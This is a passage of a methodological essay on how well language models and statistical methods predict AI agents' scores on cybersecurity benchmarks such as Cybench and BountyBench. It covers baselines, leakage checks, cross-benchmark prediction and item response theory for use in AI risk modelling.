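| Midpoint between neighbours in the true ranking | 2.3 |

A rule that uses only the release date closes about 70% of the gap in error between guessing the average and using GPT-5.1's estimates. The rule does worst in late 2025, when xAI's Grok 4.1 (39%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (82%) came out within days of each other. Knowing the developer as well helps a good deal. For the nine Claude models on the list, the midpoint between the previous and next Claude's scores misses by about 6 points. The estimators still seem to have an advantage, but it is much smaller than the comparison with 20 points suggests.

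Another weakness of CyberGym as a test is that its list of 23 agents repeats some models inside different agent software. GPT-4.1 appears four times, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet appear twice each. For these eight entries, predicting each score as the average of the other entries with the same model misses by only 2.5 points. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping one setting per model, because otherwise a program could predict one variant's score almost directly from another's.

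Zeng and Papailiopoulos provide the best available measure of how well statistics can predict scores without a language model. They collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks in a table that is more than three quarters empty. Their method, BenchPress, estimates an average level and two hidden numbers for each model and each benchmark, then combines them to fill in the missing scores. When they hid half of a model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. The first hidden number represents general capability. In the parts of the table without gaps, a single number of this kind explained 78 to 90% of the variation between models. The second hidden number separates subject areas, and CyberGym is one of the benchmarks where it matters most.

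BenchPress's error of 4.6 points is not directly comparable with GPT-5.1's error of 4.5 points on Cybench. One is a median and the other a mean, the benchmarks differ, and BenchPress uses a model's scores on many benchmarks, while GPT-5.1 was given results from only one. But BenchPress reaches errors of about this size without any information about what the benchmarks test, so an error of 5 points is not evidence that an estimator understands the tasks.

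*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter in a different forecasting problem. Zhao and colleagues gave language models the first fifth of an AI training run and asked them to predict the rest. They scored each forecast by how much it reduced the error from repeating the last observed value. On the smooth curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model reduced this error by 66%, but a curve-fitting program with no information about the experiment reduced it by 62%. On the noisy curves of reinforcement learning, where curve fitting works badly, the language model reduced the error by 43% and the program by 13%. Zhao and colleagues attribute about a third of that lead to the model reading the experiment's description and code. Comparing the language model with a good simple method showed that it added little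 on the smooth curves and more on the noisy ones. The experiment on security benchmarks lacks such a comparison.

### Agents stronger than any on the list

If an estimator correctly judges that the hidden agent scored between two visible agents, their scores limit its error. For example, if those agents scored 35% and 39%, an estimate between the two can't be off by more than 4 points. If the hidden agent scored higher than all the others, the highest visible score sets a lower limit, but the only upper limit is 100%.

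Risk models often need this second kind of estimate, because they are meant to provide warning about AI more capable than today's. But hiding one score at a time rarely tests it, because each list has at most one agent that scores higher than all the others. BountyBench's patching tasks have no such agent, because two tie for first place. Only four of the 73 hidden scores are higher than every visible score on the same benchmark and task type, so an estimator could fail badly on all four without much effect on its average.

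In the first version of the paper, the best of the 16 Cybench agents scored 55%. The revised list includes agents that scored 82% and 93%. When the researchers hide the 82% score, the estimator still has the 93% score to work from. A forecaster with only the older list would have had to guess how far above 55% the next models would score.

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 statistical methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark from its results on a small part of it. The methods worked best when the new model was similar to those seen before. When it was more accurate than all of them, the methods performed much worse, and none consistently beat simply using the model's average score on a random sample of questions. A new method designed for this situation beat that average by a modest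 amount. Language models might extrapolate better than these methods because they can draw on general knowledge about how AI develops, but four cases are too few to tell.

Having some of the new model's own scores helps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models and predicted each one's other scores using only five of its scores and data from before its release. The median error was 4.8 points, hardly worse than in their main test. This makes the method useful for filling gaps in a new system's results, but not for a hypothetical AI, which has no scores except the one that the question assumes.

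### Predicting from a description of the task

An estimator judging a risk factor has no list of other AIs' measured success rates at the same attack step, so it has to reason from what the step involves. A test of this ability should therefore vary the task and hold the agent fixed, which is the reverse of the experiment by Lorenz and Fritz.

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*. They collected 2,290 results for two subject agents, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from research papers. For each result, a language model wrote a description of the task, data and scoring method that left out the benchmark's name and all numerical results. The estimator read this description and predicted the score from 0 to 100, without seeing other agents' scores on the same task.

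The best estimator, GPT-5, missed by 14.7 points on results from 2023–2024 and by 14.8 on results from 2025. Always guessing the average score would have missed by 21.4 and 23.0. GPT-5 thus removed about a third of the error, whereas GPT-5.1 removed more than three quarters of it on Cybench. The datasets differ in many ways, so the two fractions are only roughly comparable. Still, the difference is large, and it is in the direction one would expect if much of GPT-5.1's accuracy came from seeing other agents' scores.

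GPT-5's predictions responded to the content of the tasks. Park and colleagues took 50 multiple-choice or classification tasks and changed only the number of possible answers in the description, from 2 up to 20. In all 50 cases, the predicted score tended to fall as the number of options rose, by 15.6 points on average. Scores should fall because guessing gets harder, but nobody measured whether the real scores would have fallen by as much. Two frequent faults in the 100 largest errors on tasks scored by accuracy were underestimating how mistakes accumulate over dependent steps and assuming that an agent's general ability carries over equally well to every task. Both faults would matter for cyberattacks, which consist of many dependent steps.

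Seven doctoral students in the field made 140 predictions from the same descriptions and missed by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average. GPT-5 did better than the students on these items. The task is hard for people too, so an error of 15 points doesn't mean the estimator is unusually poor.

### Has the estimator seen the answers?

All these results would mean much less if there were *leakage*, meaning that the estimators had access, through training data or search, to the answers they were meant to estimate. BountyBench and CyberGym appeared in May and June 2025, after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ends. An early version of Cybench is from August 2024, so its first results could be in the training data of both models. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the results for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which came out after all three benchmarks, are free of leakage.

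They ran two checks on the frontier estimators. In the first, they asked for each agent's Cybench score without showing any other scores or descriptions. If the estimators had memorised the results, they should have done about as well as before. Instead, their average error rose from 4.5 to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1.

This check could miss memorisation because it averages old and new results together. Eleven of the 20 Cybench results appeared after GPT-5.1's training data ends, so the model could have memorised at most nine. An estimator that remembered those nine perfectly and guessed 10% for each of the eleven newer agents would have an average error of 18.3 points, almost the same as GPT-5.1's. Detecting memorisation would require looking at the nine older results separately.

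The second check separates them by keeping only the agents whose results appeared after the estimator's cutoff. GPT-5.1's error on its eleven agents was 5.3 points, compared with 4.5 for the whole list. Claude Opus 4.1's error on its eight was 6.7 points, compared with 4.9. Both changes are within the statistical uncertainty, though that uncertainty is wide with so few agents. Guessing the average of the other agents would have given errors of 20.5 and 25.0 points on the same agents, so memorised scores can't explain most of the estimators' advantage.

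The result also suggests that estimators can use a model's name to judge roughly where it ranks. GPT-5.1 can't have learned about Claude Opus 4.6 in training, because Opus 4.6 came out long after GPT-5.1's training data ends. But the name reveals the developer and a version number higher than 4.5, which is enough to place the model near the top of the list.

The descriptions of the agents may also have helped with the predictions. Lorenz and Fritz generated them automatically from developers' documentation and research papers, and some of the Cybench descriptions hint at the result. The one for Gemini 1.5 Pro mentions that it succeeded less often than the top Anthropic and OpenAI models, and the one for Claude Opus 4 mentions a higher success rate than earlier Claude generations. In the first version of the paper, one CyberGym description reported near-zero performance for its agent, but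 the revised CyberGym descriptions contain no such remarks. Since most of the gain came from the names, the remaining hints probably had little effect, but they would have been easy to remove.

### What an audit of cancer-trial forecasts found

In a much larger study of leakage, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) had four language models forecast whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion or stop early. About three quarters were completed. She measured accuracy with the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen completed trial as more likely to finish than a randomly chosen stopped one. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect forecaster would score 1.

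One leak was in the data the models received. The trial registry lists the number of patients enrolled, which looks like part of the trial's design. But when a trial is stopped, the registry replaces the planned number with the number enrolled by then. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone gave an AUC of 0.755, while planned enrolment alone gave 0.455, no better than chance. A conventional statistical model seemed to predict outcomes fairly well, with an AUC of 0.716, but this fell to 0.556 without the enrolment figure.

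The language models lost much less when Fezzi removed the figure, but this may be because they remembered the trials. She then gave them only the design of each trial, without its title, registry number or enrolment, and asked whether they recognised it. They returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 43 to 69% of the trials. Nobody can deduce that number from a trial's design, so the models must have memorised these trials. Their yes-or-no answers about recognising a trial were uninformative, because they said yes for 89 to 99% of them.

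Her probe could improve the recall check on Cybench. Lorenz and Fritz asked for the scores without context, but the estimator may recall them only when the prompt contains the right cues. One could show it the other agents' scores, leave out the hidden agent's name, and ask it which agent is missing.

The usual safeguard against mistaking memory for prediction is to see whether accuracy holds up on recent cases. Fezzi shows that this check can mislead if the cases are grouped by the wrong date. She grouped the trials by the year their results appeared in the registry, and the language models' accuracy without the enrolment figure fell only slightly in the newest group, which seemed to rule out memory. But results appear about a year after a trial ends, and all the trials had ended before the training cutoff of Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate of the four models, so there was no unseen group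 to compare with. The same mistake could happen with benchmark scores, since a developer may announce a score long before a public leaderboard lists it.

On 136 other trials whose final status became public only after GPT-5.5's cutoff, the AUC was between 0.57 and 0.72, compared with 0.72 to 0.90 on the original trials. Harder cases may explain part of the drop. To test for memory more directly, Fezzi compared models with different cutoffs. If Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-5.5 because it remembered more, its lead should be largest on trials that ended between the two cutoffs, which only Claude could have seen. Its lead was 0.01 on those trials and 0.24 on 43 trials too recent for either model. This is the opposite of the pattern we would expect from memory, but only nine of the 43 trials stopped early, so the 0.24 figure is very uncertain.

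The audit found widespread recall and some real forecasting ability, but only the cases after the cutoff gave a usable measure of that ability. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise rates fresh data and questions about the future above attempts to detect memorisation from a model's behaviour.

### Leakage through search

An estimator with web access can look up what it doesn't remember. When Park and colleagues let GPT-5 use its built-in search, about 70% of the papers containing the answers became identifiable, so they switched to a search tool that excluded those papers. With that tool, GPT-5's error fell only from 14.7 to 14.0 points.

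Restricting a search engine to pages from before a certain date does not reliably exclude later information, because web pages change after publication. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports that about a third of the pages returned by date-restricted searches on Google and DuckDuckGo contained information from after the cutoff date. Telling the model to disregard what it learned later doesn't work either. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that language models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge is from before a given date. It proposes splitting the reasons for a forecast into individual claims and checking the date of each one.

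Careful filtering can greatly reduce the problem. For *OracleProto* (2026), a system for testing forecasts of past events, a language model checked 10,000 search results that had passed the filter and flagged 1.37% for stating later facts. Human reviewers confirmed every flagged result and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 others. The rate per page is low, but a forecast may draw on many pages, and one leaking page is enough to reveal the answer.

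The cleanest way to avoid leakage is to ask the model for predictions before the results are public. Park and colleagues collected 79 results from newly released papers and had GPT-5 predict them before search engines had indexed the papers. Without search, its error was 15.0 points, about the same as on the older results, so its modest ability to predict scores from descriptions doesn't seem to come from leakage.

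### Predicting how algorithms perform on invented data

Researchers can also rule out memorised answers by inventing the test cases. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight language models to predict how well four causal discovery algorithms would perform. These algorithms use a table of data to produce a network showing which variables influence which others. Nine of the datasets were standard ones that appear in many papers, and four were synthetic ones made for the study. The researchers ran every algorithm 100 times on every dataset to establish its true average performance on four measures, and asked the language models for a range that would contain each average.

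The language models' ranges contained the true average in 15.9% of cases, whereas ranges drawn at random would have contained it in 36.5%. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did better than random, with 39.4%, and the other seven models scored between 5.8% and 15.4%. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because random ranges cover about a third of the scale on average if both ends are random. But the models could also have given wide ranges when they were uncertain, and they evidently didn't do so when they should have.

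Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the models' limited success to memory. The models did better on the standard datasets (17.7%) than on the synthetic ones (11.7%), and their predictions differed less on the standard ones. Both results may instead reflect the size of the networks. The success rate on the synthetic datasets fell from 20.3% with 12 variables to 6.2% with 60, so the models did better on the smallest synthetic dataset than on the standard datasets overall. Their predictions also differed more on larger networks. They differed about as much on a standard dataset with 11 variables as on the synthetic one with 12, and nearly as much on the largest standard dataset as on the largest synthetic one.

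Claude's results fit the memory explanation poorly, since its ranges contained the true value more often on synthetic data (47%) than on standard data (36%). Venkatesh and colleagues note that Claude did worse on synthetic data for one algorithm, LiNGAM, which they describe as having the most extensive benchmark literature of the four. The drop was 16 percentage points, but the synthetic figure rests on only 16 comparisons, so chance could easily produce it. Claude's ranges were also about four times as wide on the synthetic data, and wider ranges are more likely to contain the true value.

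The models received the name of the algorithm and a few facts about the dataset, such as the number of variables, but no results of other algorithms on the same data. In two of the three versions of the question, the researchers also told them to answer without showing any reasoning, whereas GPT-5.1 wrote long chains of reasoning for its Cybench predictions. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the low success rate is due to the missing reference scores and how much to the way the researchers asked.

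## Predicting performance on one benchmark from another

When Lorenz and Fritz hide one Cybench score, the estimator can still see how other agents did on the same 40 tasks. Risk modellers have no comparable data to give the estimator, so it has to use evidence about one set of tasks to answer a question about another. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an introduction to SaferAI's models, gives the kind of question they ask: how likely is a certain attacker to succeed with a certain technique against a certain target, given an AI that can solve Cybench tasks up to a stated difficulty?

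*Cross-benchmark prediction* has the same form. The estimator learns how a subject agent did on benchmark A and predicts how it did on benchmark B:

risk estimate: P(attack step succeeds | score on A)

cross-benchmark prediction: P(agent solves a task from B | score on A)

To answer either question, the estimator has to judge how hard the target is and how much of the ability behind the score on A carries over to it. But researchers can check the answer to the second question by running the agent on B.

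The test also bears on a complaint from some of SaferAI's experts that the benchmark task in a question had little to do with the attack step they were judging. SaferAI's researchers say that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach. If a Cybench score barely predicts results on other security tasks, it is unlikely to predict success at a real attack step. General forecasting tests don't settle this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that efforts such as ForecastBench, which compares human and AI forecasters, have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

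### Setting up the test

The experimenter needs two benchmarks, A and B, that the same agents have taken. Scores on A are the evidence for predicting scores on B, so A has to separate the agents. A benchmark that nearly all of them pass is useless for this, and Cybench is becoming one, since the best agent on Lorenz and Fritz's list already solves 93% of it. Scores on B should be easier to predict the more B resembles A.

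A total score, such as 8 tasks out of 40, doesn't show which eight the agent solved. SaferAI's method of naming the hardest task the AI can solve gives the estimator something concrete to reason about, but relies on the difficulty ranking being right. The content of the task can also distort the estimate. For some risk factors, Murray and colleagues' estimator gave a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. They suggest that the estimator may have responded to how relevant the task was to the attack step, or that its difficulty judgments may have been more accurate than their ranking. Results for individual tasks could help decide between these explanations. If the estimator was right about the difficulty, more agents should have solved the task ranked as harder than the one ranked as easier.

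The experimenter must also decide whether to show the agent's name. The AI in a risk question is usually hypothetical and has no name, so hiding the name is closer to the real task. An estimator that sees the name can ignore the score on A and answer from the agent's reputation or from leaked results. Running the test with only the name, only the score, and both could show how much the score contributes.

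The BountyBench experiment by Lorenz and Fritz includes a small version of this kind of prediction, because even without names the estimators could see the same agent's scores on the other two task types. Their predictions without names still correlated weakly with the actual results, whereas the correlation was negative on Cybench and CyberGym, where they had no such scores to use. The estimators therefore seem to have learned something from the agent's results on related tasks, although much less than from the names.

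However, an agent's score on one kind of task can't simply be used as the prediction for another. Lorenz and Fritz also tried predicting each BountyBench score as the average of the agent's other two scores, and the predictions had a correlation of −0.42 with the actual scores. On average, the rule predicts the highest scores for detection (about 51%), which is by far the hardest of the three task types, and the lowest for patching (24%), which is the easiest, with exploitation in between (31%). A cross-benchmark prediction has to account for the difference in difficulty before it can use the agent's ability.

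The estimator can answer with a single success rate for B or with a probability for each task. The single rate is closer to what SaferAI asks for, which is the average chance of success over attempts that vary in the attacker's skill and the target's defences. Separate probabilities show whether the estimator gives harder tasks lower chances of success. They also allow a consistency check, because their average should equal the rate the estimator gives for the whole benchmark.

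Scoring a separate probability for each task requires a record of every success and failure. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes BountyBench outcomes for individual tasks, including successes by an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet against flaws in zipp and InvokeAI. But the collection appears to contain only successes, since it shows a perfect average even for agents that failed most of the benchmark. A researcher would have to add the failures before using it.

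### Why more agents are not enough

The scores described earlier, such as mean absolute error and calibration error, apply here too, but the errors have a structure that makes a small test look larger than it is. If an estimator thinks that patching is harder than it really is, its predictions for all the agents on B will tend to be too low. We can write its error for agent *i* on target *b* as

error = *s_b* + *u_ib*

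where *s_b* is the shared error from misjudging the target and *u_ib* is the rest. With *T* targets and *n* agents on each, and independent errors, the average error has a standard error of

√(*σ_s*²/*T* + *σ_u*²/(*Tn*))

where *σ_s* and *σ_u* are the typical sizes of the two parts. Suppose these are 15 and 10 points. A test with three targets and ten agents on each then measures the estimator's average bias with a standard error of 8.9 points. Using 100 agents on each target reduces this only to 8.7, while using 30 targets with ten agents each reduces it to 2.8.

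The error shared across agents matters most to risk modellers because every risk factor is a new target. A test with a single pair of benchmarks gives only one observation of that error, however many agents it includes.

### One language model and six results

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, illustrates how much an estimator would need to know. It solved about 20% of Cybench. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested two agents built on it, their own C-Agent and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The table compares the agents' results with four ways of predicting them. The second row contains invented but reasonable guesses. All figures are percentages, except the average miss, which is in percentage points.

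| | Detect | Exploit | Patch | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the Cybench score | 20 | 20 | 20 | 37 |
| Guess from the task descriptions | 10 | 40 | 50 | 17 |
| Average of the other nine agents | 3 | 41–42 | 55–58 | 13 |
| Best prediction that ignores the software | 5 | 62.5 | 73.75 | 6 |
| **Actual: C-Agent** | 5 | 67.5 | 60 | |
| **Actual: Claude Code** | 5 | 57.5 | 87.5 | |

An estimator that knew what the tasks involve could probably rank the difficulty of detection correctly. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024), the benchmark's announcement, explains that a Cybench puzzle requires both finding a vulnerability and exploiting it. BountyBench separates these stages and, according to Stanford AI Lab, adds repair. In a detection task, the agent must find a flaw in a large, real codebase, while in the exploitation and repair tasks it already knows the flaw and must exploit or patch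 it. It makes sense that detection is harder than a puzzle and that exploiting a known flaw is easier. But this reasoning gives only the order, so the estimator couldn't use it to predict that the exploitation score would be near 60% rather than 35%.

The rules of the test also affect scores. BountyBench, for example, gives agents up to three attempts at each task. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one attempt would succeed 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³) if its three attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent tends to fail a task for the same reason each time, so the true gain is smaller. An estimator that doesn't know the rule could still be far off, even if it judged the tasks perfectly.

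A prediction for B also depends partly on how much computing effort the testers allowed. Testers usually cap the number of steps, the amount of text or the time an agent may use. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes new evidence that tests run under standard limits may now understate what models can do on cyber tasks.

The effect of the agent's software is the hardest thing to predict. Claude Code and C-Agent use the same language model, but Claude Code patched 11 more of the 40 vulnerabilities. That 27.5-point difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. C-Agent's 10-point lead in exploitation could easily be due to chance. Claude Code is a coding tool, so its advantage at repairing code is perhaps unsurprising, but better software does not help every model. Yan recounts in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*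 that a better terminal and web search raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Cybench score from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's. An estimator given only "Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 20% on Cybench" must make the same predictions for both BountyBench agents, and even the best possible predictions would be off by 6 points on average.

BountyBench scores detection and exploitation separately, so the phrase "BountyBench score" can mislead. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers got no useful help from AI in the period their baselines cover. They support this by noting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 5% of BountyBench, but that figure is the detection rate. Criminals who use a flaw that someone else has already published need the skill that the exploitation tasks measure, and C-Agent scored 67.5% on those. The error may have little effect on the baselines, which come mostly from older data, but an estimator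 given the 5% figure as evidence would underrate the AI considerably.

The averages of the other nine agents do better than the invented guesses, even without using the Cybench score. Most of the difficulty in this example is knowing how hard the three kinds of task are. A few measured results on B show this directly, but no such results exist for a risk factor.

### SaferAI's tests of its estimator

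SaferAI tested its estimator before using it at scale in the risk models. Murray and colleagues cite a 2025 technical report for these experiments, *LLM-Simulated Expert Judgement for Quantitative AI Risk Estimation*, by Quarks and others at SaferAI. One of the four tests SaferAI describes has a measured answer. In that test, the estimator predicted the first-solve time of each Cybench task, which is the time the fastest human team needed, from a description of the task. SaferAI says the estimator captured the signals of difficulty.

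This covers the half of a cross-benchmark prediction that the Claude example showed to be so important, but not the other half, which is how an agent of known ability would perform on tasks of that difficulty. Capturing the signal also depends more on resolution than on calibration, since an estimator could rank the tasks correctly and still give twice the correct time for each one.

The other three tests have no true values to compare the estimates with. SaferAI checked that uplift estimates rise with the difficulty of the benchmark task, that they respond sensibly to stronger attackers or better defences, and that their trends resemble those in human experts' estimates. An estimator that failed these tests would be suspect, but it could pass them even if all its estimates were far too high or far too low.

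SaferAI's prompt tells the estimator that its past estimates have been overconfident and warns it against relying on round figures. Before giving a final value, the estimator must compare its estimate with the baseline, both as a ratio and as a difference, and consider whether the result makes sense. The same prompt would work for a cross-benchmark test if B's tasks replaced the attack step and a weak agent's success rate on B replaced the baseline. This would test the procedure that the risk models use, whereas the experiment by Lorenz and Fritz gave the estimator a list of other agents' scores.

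SaferAI also used its two benchmarks to check the estimator's consistency:

1. Take an AI whose results on both Cybench and BountyBench are known.
2. Ask for a risk factor's value given the AI's level on Cybench.
3. Ask again, giving its level on BountyBench instead.
4. Compare the answers, which should be the same because the AI is the same.

The answers were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, which SaferAI takes as evidence that the estimator is internally consistent. This is some evidence that the choice of benchmark doesn't drive the result. But the answers could both be wrong, and an estimator that ignored the benchmark and always returned the baseline would give identical answers. A 3.6-point gap is also substantial compared with the uplift of 5 to 10 points that the human experts in SaferAI's pilot study estimated for the AI systems of the time.

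### Prediction from a general capability factor

Statistical methods can also predict B from A, and they need no understanding of either benchmark. The simplest ones give each agent a general capability factor. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), place AI models and benchmarks on a common scale in this way. The predicted score of agent *i* on benchmark *b* is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α_b*(*C_i* − *D_b*)))

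Here *C_i* is the agent's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α_b* is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. To predict an agent's score on B from its score on A, one estimates its capability from the score on A, estimates B's difficulty and slope from other agents' scores on both benchmarks, and puts these numbers into the formula.

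Suppose C-Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only agent with results on both benchmarks, and every slope is 1. It scores 20% on Cybench, so its capability is 1.39 units below Cybench's difficulty. It scores 67.5% on exploitation, so its capability is 0.73 units above the difficulty of those tasks. The exploitation tasks are therefore 2.12 units easier than Cybench. A new agent that scores 55% on Cybench is 0.20 units above Cybench's difficulty and 2.32 units above that of exploitation, so the formula predicts that it will score 91% on exploitation. The same calculation predicts 20% for detection.

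One reference agent is not enough to trust these figures, because its scores can't determine the slopes. The predicted detection score is 10% if detection's slope is half of Cybench's, and 56% if it is twice Cybench's. Estimating a slope requires at least two reference agents of different ability, and in practice more, because their scores are noisy.

The score on A is also noisy. For an agent that solved 8 of 40 Cybench tasks, the Wilson interval for its true rate runs from about 10% to 35%. Even if we knew the difficulties and slopes exactly, the prediction for exploitation could lie anywhere from 49% to 82%. Combining many benchmarks gives a much better measure of capability, and a single combined factor explained most of the variation in the scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected. But a risk question about a hypothetical AI usually includes only one score.

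A general factor also explains the two Claude agents' results poorly. Claude Code scored 87.5% on patching and the other agent scored 60%, but Claude Code wasn't clearly better at exploiting flaws. If the patching gap came from general capability, it should have been. An estimator given a description of what each agent's software is for could in principle predict these results better.

### Item response theory

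Item response theory (IRT) applies the same curve to single tasks. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, explains that the method comes from exam design. It gives every student an ability that is comparable across different sets of questions, and every question a difficulty that is comparable across different students. One can then predict how likely a student is to answer a question that this student has never seen. In the common two-parameter version, agent *i* solves task *j* with probability

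P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a_j*(*θ_i* − *d_j*)))

where *θ_i* is the agent's ability, *d_j* is the task's difficulty, and *a_j* measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. The predicted score on B is the average of these probabilities over B's tasks.

If other agents have taken B, their results reveal the difficulty of its tasks. Peters uses a method from the evaluation organisation METR that takes difficulty from human working time instead. For each AI model, Peters fits a curve to its successes and failures and reads off the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If this length is *h*, the chance of solving a task that takes a person time *t* is

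P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

with *β* setting the steepness. As an invented example, a model with *h* = 10 minutes and *β* = 0.6 would solve 30% of tasks that take 40 minutes and 16% of tasks that take 160 minutes. If half the tasks on B took 10 minutes and half took 160, its expected score would be 33%.

This makes a prediction possible even when no agent has attempted B. In that case, the general capability factor can't be used without some other source for B's difficulty. The method assumes that human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. The first Cybench results supported this assumption. According to Yan, no agent working without guidance solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. But good human times are scarce. Peters used recorded first-solve times for Cybench but had to estimate times for two other sets of competition tasks with help from AI,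 and BountyBench has no reliable times. A task can also take people a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult.

Language models could be useful here in a smaller role than SaferAI gives them. They would estimate how long each of B's tasks would take a skilled person, and the fitted curve would convert those times into a predicted success rate for the agent. SaferAI's test with first-solve times is directly relevant to this use. A bad prediction would also be easier to trace to its cause, because one could check the estimated times and the curve separately.

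Other models replace the single ability with several narrower ones, so they can represent an agent that is good at algebra but poor at geometry. The prediction for a task then depends on the abilities that task requires. One such model from 2026 reached a mean AUC of 0.77 to 0.86 across pairs of mathematics benchmarks. The AUC measures how well the model separates tasks the agent solved from tasks it failed.

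Halving all the predicted probabilities would leave the AUC unchanged, so these good results are not evidence of calibration. Two mathematics benchmarks are also much more alike than a hacking puzzle and a step in a ransomware attack. A test of an estimator for risk models would have to compare it with such a method on security benchmarks, using an error measure that penalises predictions for being too high or too low.

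### How much must an estimator add?

Statistical methods take little compute and give the same answer every time, so a language model is worth using only if it predicts better or works where they can't. An experimenter could measure its contribution by varying how many other agents' results on B both methods receive. With no results, a regression can't be fitted, but the language model can still reason from the description of the tasks. The regression should improve quickly as the experimenter provides results from one, two, five or ten agents. If it predicts better than the language model after two results, the model's prior information about B is less useful than two measurements.

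The low end of this scale matters most for risk models. A risk factor has one known or roughly known value, the baseline, which corresponds to a single weak agent's result on B. One value can set the level of the curve but not its slope, which describes how far ability on A carries over to the target.

In the pilot study's malware step, the baseline chance of success was 25%, and the experts estimated a 40–65% chance with an AI that solves practically all of Cybench. If an AI that solves 5% of Cybench gives no useful help and "practically all" means 95%, these estimates imply a slope between 0.12 and 0.29 in the general capability formula, where Cybench has a slope of 1. With a slope of 1 for the malware step too, the formula would predict a 99% chance. The baseline doesn't determine which slope is right, so whoever makes the estimate has to choose one based on knowledge of the two tasks.

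Existing experiments cover the two extremes of how much information a model gets before predicting a score. Park and colleagues gave GPT-5 only a description of each task, whereas GPT-5.1 received 19 other agents' scores on Cybench and removed a much larger share of the error. A risk question provides only one baseline, so it is much closer to the first case.

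## Grading the tests by how similar the benchmarks are

Predicting one benchmark from another takes no insight if the two are nearly the same test. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) publishes the scores of 11 language models on 15 benchmarks, including two sets of difficult mathematics problems, OlympiadBench and OmniMath. Using each model's OlympiadBench score as the prediction for OmniMath would give an average error of 4.5 percentage points, the same as GPT-5.1's average error on Cybench. MATH-500 and AMC 22–24 are also sets of mathematics problems, but copying scores from one to the other would give an error of 31.5 points.

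The error in a cross-benchmark test therefore means little unless we know how similar the benchmarks are. An experimenter could test several pairs of benchmarks, order the pairs from most to least similar, and report how the error changes as similarity falls. If the error hardly grows, there is some reason to trust the estimator on a target that doesn't closely resemble any benchmark, such as a step in a real attack, but if it grows quickly, good results on similar benchmarks don't justify that trust.

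### Ways to measure similarity

Two benchmarks can be similar in the skills they require, their format and scoring, their realism, the tasks they contain, or which agents do well on them. Cybench and BountyBench, the two benchmarks in SaferAI's risk models, are a useful pair for trying out these measures of similarity.

To measure *shared skills*, one can label every task with the main skill it requires and add up what the benchmarks have in common:

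overlap in skills = Σ_k min(*a_k*, *b_k*)

Here *a_k* and *b_k* are the shares of tasks on benchmarks A and B that mainly require skill *k*. Suppose A is 40% cryptography, 30% web security and 30% reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), while B is 60% web security and 40% reverse engineering. The overlap is 0 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Cybench covers these three areas as well as forensics and exploitation, whereas BountyBench focuses on flaws in working software. Murray and colleagues generally use Cybench for risk factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploitation or production systems, so they evidently think the skills only partly overlap. If the estimator labels the tasks, a mistake about what a task requires would distort both the prediction and the measure of similarity.

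*Format and scoring* are easier to compare. On both benchmarks, an agent works on a computer and a program checks the result, so they are much more like each other than like a multiple-choice exam. But on Cybench the agent has to recover hidden text, while on BountyBench it has to produce a working exploit or a repair.

It is better to compare the *realism* of benchmarks one feature at a time than to count the features each shares with real attacks, because two benchmarks can get the same count for different features. For example, the count could cover real software, a flaw that the attacker has to find, and defenders who respond. Cybench puzzles would get one point out of three because the agent has to find the flaw, and BountyBench's exploitation tasks would get one because the software is real. Cybench's software is artificial, the agent in BountyBench's exploitation tasks already knows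 the flaw, and neither has defenders who respond.

*Item overlap* is the share of B's tasks that also appear in A, exactly or with small changes. Cybench and BountyBench probably have none, because Cybench uses competition puzzles and BountyBench uses vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes. BountyBench and CyberGym both use vulnerabilities from existing software, so anyone pairing them would need to check whether they share projects or vulnerabilities.

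*Score correlation* compares the agents' results instead of the tasks. It requires many agents with scores on both benchmarks, and Lorenz and Fritz collected BountyBench rates for only ten agents. Even if all ten also had Cybench scores, a measured correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9.

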